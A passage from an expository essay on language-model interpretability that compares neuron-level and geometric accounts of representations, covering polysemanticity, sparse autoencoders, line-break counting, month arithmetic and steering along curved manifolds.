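An average can still hide effects that occur only in certain contexts. The method also works less well on some models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the plain logit lens did better than the J-Lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The logit lens already worked well on GPT-2, so this may be weak evidence about Llama.

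Shone and Dunlap reconsidered three reasons for abandoning neurons by using the lens, switching neurons off, and moving their outputs to other layers.

One was polysemanticity. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still respond to many unrelated things. The "John" neuron, for example, looks polysemantic if we list its inputs, but what it adds looks simple.

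Another was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. This was true in that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Under superposition, we would expect many of them to have no recognisable connection to it.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This addressed the remaining objection, which was that neurons in different layers couldn't be compared because representations change from layer to layer.

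### One space or many

That last finding bears on the mapping account. If each layer had its own semantic space, as Trim proposed, a vector that meant "John" in layer 28 should mean something else in layer 15, just as the same map reference points to different places on different maps. If the vector means roughly the same thing in both layers, the layers share a space for most of the network's depth. Each token's representation then moves within that shared space, and "moving from one space to the next" wrongly describes what happens between neighbouring layers.

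This is consistent with the changes that other researchers measured across depth. French and Chinese texts can move closer together in the middle layers and then apart again while the directions keep their meanings. A roughly stable set of directions is also compatible with some of the drift that Belrose and colleagues found, especially near the first and last layers.

The finding also counts against Trim's view that directions have meaning only locally. A neuron adds the same vector wherever the token's representation is. If that addition has a similar effect in many texts and at many depths, the direction has a meaning that doesn't depend much on location. The J-lens can't establish this by itself because it averages over locations, so moving outputs between layers is the stronger test.

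In plain image classifiers such as VGG, each layer does produce a new space with its own axes, so none of this applies to them.

### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

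The objection is hard to dismiss, because almost any two things have something in common if we search long enough. A person who has seen cats, cars and pool tables can come up with "V shape" afterwards. Testing an explanation on new cases guards against this, and some of Cammarata's explanations do well on such tests. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of encoded characters and to some Bengali. Decoding the strings revealed "pr" words, as the explanation had predicted, though nobody could see them in the encoded text.

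In reply to the general complaint, Cammarata argues that the exact percentage matters little and that the important question is why things share a neuron. A neuron with two or three related meanings can be studied as it is, but an arbitrary mixture of meanings has to be separated first. Tigges and colleagues similarly accept that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on how one defines a concept, so they classify neurons by their role in the network's computation. These replies narrow the claim to one that arbitrary mixtures are rare, which could be true even if many neurons lack a short, precise definition.

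Nanda also doubts that we can fully understand a network by understanding its individual neurons. Hindustan Times reports an example in which a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. We couldn't learn of the plan from a description of either one. Similarly, we could know every vᵢ in the neuron sum without knowing what later layers do with a particular combination of them.

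Two results support this concern. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that single neurons explained AlexNet less completely than its principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and were harder for people to understand. AlexNet is an old design, though, and Cammarata argues that older architectures were unusually messy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons in newer language models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, adding a neuron's output vector steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

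Cammarata proposes mapping the whole network instead of searching for a concept such as "deception" in isolation. Each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing, so the work should become easier as they map more of the network. Larger models should also have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. This approach might be most of what interpretability needs, though Cammarata calls that hope highly speculative.

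### More neurons per token

The size of the map is a separate problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether Goodfire's sparsity result held in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. They measured how many MLP neurons each model had to keep at every token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues.

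Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
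| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The two studies used different tests, which may explain why these numbers seem far from the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed. Choosing between "has" and "have" is one small part of a prediction, and Arora and colleagues left the other neurons at their average activations instead of setting them to zero. A rise of 2.9% is also a somewhat stricter test for larger models, because they usually start with lower errors, so the same percentage is a smaller amount.

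The study doesn't refute Cammarata's 90% figure, because it measures how many neurons matter, not what they mean. A model could need 286,000 neurons for one token even if each had a clear meaning. A person still couldn't read that many, so any full explanation of a single prediction would have to group the neurons or rely on AI to summarise them.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 92.2% depends on what one counts. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each token, but left alone a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12%.

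The router may also make neurons look simpler than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons seemed unusually selective, with their strongest activations limited to a few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent simplicity in those models therefore came from dividing the representation space into regions before the neurons were applied. The group has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

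## Curved surfaces and the neurons that compute on them

A layer's neurons and attention heads move points around its space, so the mapping account and the neuron-level account can both be true of the same layer. If we knew every weight, we could work out where each point goes, but the reverse doesn't hold, because different sets of neurons can produce the same movement.

The choice between the accounts is therefore partly a practical question of which description is shorter, predicts better and is a better guide to interventions. We can compare them on these points in two language models for which researchers have worked out both the geometry and the parts that produce it.

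### Directions, regions and curves

Much of the disagreement concerns the shape of a concept inside a layer. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a representation contains more of a concept the further it lies along that concept's direction. This suits concepts that vary in strength, but not the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need several dimensions. The days are a standard example because they lie on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. The direction from one day to the next changes around the circle, as Trim's view of directions would predict.

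A concept could also be represented as a region. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed that a language model represents a category such as "mammal, bird, fish" as a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are the category's members. They also proposed that hierarchies produce right angles, so the step from "animal" to "mammal" would be perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

The objection is that similar geometry appears for arbitrary groupings in a high-dimensional space. Any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, including "lorry", "rose" and "violin". Right angles can also arise automatically. Take six unrelated words whose vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Call all six the parent category and any two of them the child, and represent each category by its average:

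p = (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6)
c = (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Both p · p and c · p equal 1/6, so (c − p) · p = 0 and the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent. Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in a large layer, so random groups of words would give almost the same result. Park and colleagues estimated their category vectors with a more elaborate method than averaging, but the shape alone is still weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if a word they left out of the estimate, such as "badger", fell where the other mammals do.

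The third proposal is a curved manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, treat a representation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s

For a sentence about a cold Tuesday, one point might lie on a circle of weekdays and another on a curve of temperatures. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray from zero. Bhalla and colleagues present the sum as a working model and don't claim that real networks follow it exactly.

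### Counting characters in a line

Emails and source code often break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict when the next word won't fit, although it receives tokens with no indication of their length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, first released by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current line has 42. The model predicts a line break if the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but predicts the word itself if it is "tin".

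The researchers averaged the model's early representations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The curve keeps the 150 counts distinguishable without being as long as a straight line would have to be, or using 150 dimensions to give each count its own perpendicular direction. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so someone relying on the probe might have concluded that the count lay along a single direction.

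The model then compares the count with the line width, which it represents on a second curve at the newline tokens. An attention head multiplies the current token's representation by one table of weights and each earlier token's by another, then takes the inner product of the first result with each of the others. The larger the product, the more the head draws on that earlier token. In one head, the tables rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

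A flat circle shows why this helps. Put count i at an angle of 2i degrees and width k at 2k degrees, and let the head turn every count by another 16 degrees. For vectors of length 1, the product is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = cos(2i + 16 − 2k)

The score is highest when k − i is 8, so the head detects that eight characters remain, whether the line of text has 42 of 50 characters or 72 of 80. If both quantities lay along a single straight line, the head could only multiply one by the other, and the product would not peak at any particular difference.

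A single head can't measure the distance. On the circle, it gives the same score whether 3 or 13 characters remain. In Claude, one head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates all the distances that matter. After finding one such head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted from the geometry that there would be others.

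Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't about 91% of the time.

Deleting the six-dimensional count subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a newline. Replacing the count's representation with the average one for another count also changed whether the model broke the line. This is perhaps the closest known case in a language model to Trim's series of meaningful geometric steps, though the steps act on only a few dimensions of the residual stream.

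Attention heads affected the count four times as much as the MLPs did, so an audit of only the MLP neurons would have missed most of the mechanism. For five heads in the first layer, each head's output lies along a nearly straight ray, and the outputs form the curve only when added together.

Studying the geometry alone would also have missed things. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching, but made little progress because they hadn't yet distinguished the character count from the line width. They learned what to look for from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of its features, each active over a range of counts such as 35 to 55, described the curve closely.

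Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks a new starting point in files that list changes to code. This led the researchers to predict that "@@" would disrupt line breaking in other text, which the curve would not have suggested. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text did draw these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupt the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the disruptive ones mostly came from code.

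Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two views of the same object, but say that a list of features is a needlessly complicated description, though a true one. They call this a "complexity tax". They could use the curve because each point on it is labeled with a known number, the character count. They had no such label for the process that chose the word "aluminum", so they used only features for that part.

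### Adding months as numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, where it could start at August and go halfway round.

It does the addition on circles, but not on the circle of months. On a circle with period T, the number n lies at an angle of 360n/T degrees, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 6 + 8:

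| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of angles | Number at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4 |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14 |

Each circle gives only the remainder after dividing by its period, so 4 and 14 share a point on the period-10 circle, and 14 and 34 share one on the period-20 circle. The model also has circles with periods of 50 and 100, which separate larger numbers. The small circles help because 14 and 15 are 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle but on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons for the period-2 circle, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers.

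Adding angles requires multiplication, as the formula for the cosine of a sum shows:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Llama's gated neurons multiply two values computed from their input, which makes them well suited to this. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that perform the addition for ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. For questions about months, weekdays or hours, one factor in about 17 of these neurons depended on the starting point and the other on how far to move. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, and the neurons for one circle combine to give a point at the angle of the answer. Neurons with fixed output directions can therefore build a curved representation, even though the direction of a step changes along the curve.

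Similar methods appear in other models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that adds angles on several circles at once. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three mid-sized language models place numbers on helices and add them in much the same way.

The evidence for Llama's method comes mainly from patching. Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer "February". They also copied the result of a question about months into an addition problem. Over 60% of the time, the model gave the sum before wrapping, such as 14 rather than 2, counting cases where it gave that sum plus 100. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the model gave different numbers for them, which it could not have done if the sum had been computed on a circle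 of 12 months.

Switching off the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. Most of the new errors involved two large numbers, so the 28 probably leave out some neurons for the larger circles.

The circle of months was the most visible geometry in this case, but it suggested the wrong algorithm. It was easy to find at the word "August", but at the final token, where the model does the sum, probes couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25. Engels and colleagues had shown that moving a representation along such a circle changes the answer predictably. Both results can be true if the circle represents the month named in the question but the model does the sum elsewhere.

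A list of the neurons' inputs would also have been confusing. One neuron responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. It looks polysemantic unless we know it works on a circle of period 10. The researchers found the 28 neurons by first locating the subspace that held the answer and then checking which neurons wrote to it.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a general circuit gives us reason to trust the model on new sums, as long as the model keeps using it. That trust shouldn't extend to the final answer. When the model gave a wrong answer to a question about months, patching showed that it had the right sum in 63% of the interventions. It then failed to turn a number such as 30 into the right month, and Feucht and colleagues haven't worked out how it does that step.

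The researchers also had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to steer the answers reliably. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* therefore calls the account compelling but incomplete. The study covers only forward steps in one model, so it doesn't show how Llama finds the month four months before July.

### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways the straight directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could represent a curved manifold, which we can illustrate with a circle of weekdays:

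- In compact capture, a few shared directions act as axes for the whole circle, and their activations give the position of each day.
- In shattering, each day has its own direction, and no two days share one.
- In dilution, many directions each cover part of the circle and overlap, so Tuesday might activate one for early weekdays and another for midweek.

To find out which happens in practice, they trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added directions well beyond the number of dimensions it occupied, which indicates dilution. In the case of calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Together the features contained all the information, but no individual feature revealed the curve.

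Labels can make this worse. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a manifold of words arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". Automated descriptions of the SAE features that reconstruct it include words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history and the sides of triangles. A reader would be unlikely to guess from these descriptions that the manifold is about rhyme.

Dilution may also explain why different SAEs find different features in the same model, since a curve can be divided into features in many ways. It may explain some steering failures too, because pushing along a feature that fits only part of a curve moves the representation off the curve.

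Bhalla and colleagues tried to put the pieces back together by looking at which features were active at the same time. If sᵢ is 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't, they fitted

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to occur together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for the other features. Both signs are useful because features that exclude each other can still belong to the same manifold. For example, "Tuesday" and "Friday" features might never occur together because they cover different parts of one circle. Grouping features by the strength of these links recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the features' directions did not work well, because features for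 two parts of a circle can point in unrelated directions. Bhalla and colleagues still call the regrouping unreliable, because some features mix several roles.

### Features with several dimensions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) changed the method to look for whole subspaces from the start. Its block-sparse featurizers group directions into blocks of, say, three. Only a few blocks are active for each input, but an active block can use all its directions freely. The size of the block's activation shows how strongly a concept is present, and the activation's position within the block shows which version of the concept is present.

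Grouping directions into blocks can give a shorter description. Suppose a model has 1,000 blocks of three directions, and ten blocks are active. Identifying those ten takes about 78 bits. An SAE with 3,000 separate directions and 30 active would need about 239 bits. Both methods would also have to list 30 activation values. Fel and colleagues also counted the bits needed for those values, the reconstruction error and the directions themselves. Their method described the representations of DINOv3, a vision model, in fewer bits than an SAE at every setting they tried, and blocks of two to four dimensions did best.

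When the researchers allowed each block 16 dimensions, the average block effectively used about three. But the method selects for concepts that occupy small subspaces, so this doesn't show that all of the model's concepts do. On artificial data, block-sparse featurizers recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each known manifold, compared with about 53% for an SAE. This result also calls for caution, because the researchers built the data from exactly the kind of sum that their method assumes.

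InceptionV1's curve detectors are a better test because other researchers had already studied them, both as neurons and as SAE features. Fel and colleagues found one block that covered every angle continuously. It also contained a pattern that repeats every 180 degrees, which explains why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. The neurons do respond as earlier researchers described, but a list of them leaves out the continuous variable they share. Cammarata co-authored the paper despite defending the neuron-level account.

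Block-sparse featurizers don't fully replace neurons. Rotating the axes inside a block leaves the description unchanged, so a block can represent the angle of a curve without specifying which neurons compute it. In the companion article *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun also accept that the method is unlikely to suit every kind of model.

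### Steering along a curve

A circle of the days of the week shows how steering in a straight line can produce unnatural representations. If the seven days sit at equal angles around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, so it isn't close to any day. The midpoint of the shorter arc between them is on the circle, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

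Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted one curve to the model's representations of each answer and another to its normal output probabilities. Then they moved the representation from one answer to another by each route and added up how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs:

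| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The outputs strayed about 2.8 times less along the curve than along the straight route. Along the curve, probability moved smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight route, it jumped between days that weren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token became more likely than any day.

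They also ran the test in reverse, searching for changes to the representation that would make the outputs follow their normal curve. These paths were closer to the curve of representations than a straight line was. The match was good for weekdays (R² = 0.77) but weaker for ages (R² = 0.47). The search had no access to the fitted curve of representations, so the agreement is evidence that the model's outputs depend on the curve's shape.

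A small video model that predicts a car's position on a hill gave similar results. Moving along the curve slid the car smoothly uphill, while moving in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump. Following a curve can also reduce side effects. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model predicted numbers from a distribution with a particular average and spread. Steering the average in a straight line disturbed the spread, while following the curve kept the predictions closer to the intended distribution.

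Following the curve has little benefit for someone who only wants to replace "Monday" with "Thursday", because the curved and straight routes start and end in nearly the same places. Fitting the curve also required knowing the order of the days, letters or ages. Wurgaft and colleagues haven't tested concepts such as flattery or refusal, which have no obvious order and show up over many words. If a concept lies along a straight direction, a fixed vector may be enough, as in Shone and Dunlap's steering with single neurons.

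Successful steering also doesn't show that a model reasons by moving along the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama at layer 28, ten layers after the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in the same model. By then the model has turned the sum back into a day or month. The circle at layer 28 controls which day or month the model outputs, but the model computed the answer on other circles.
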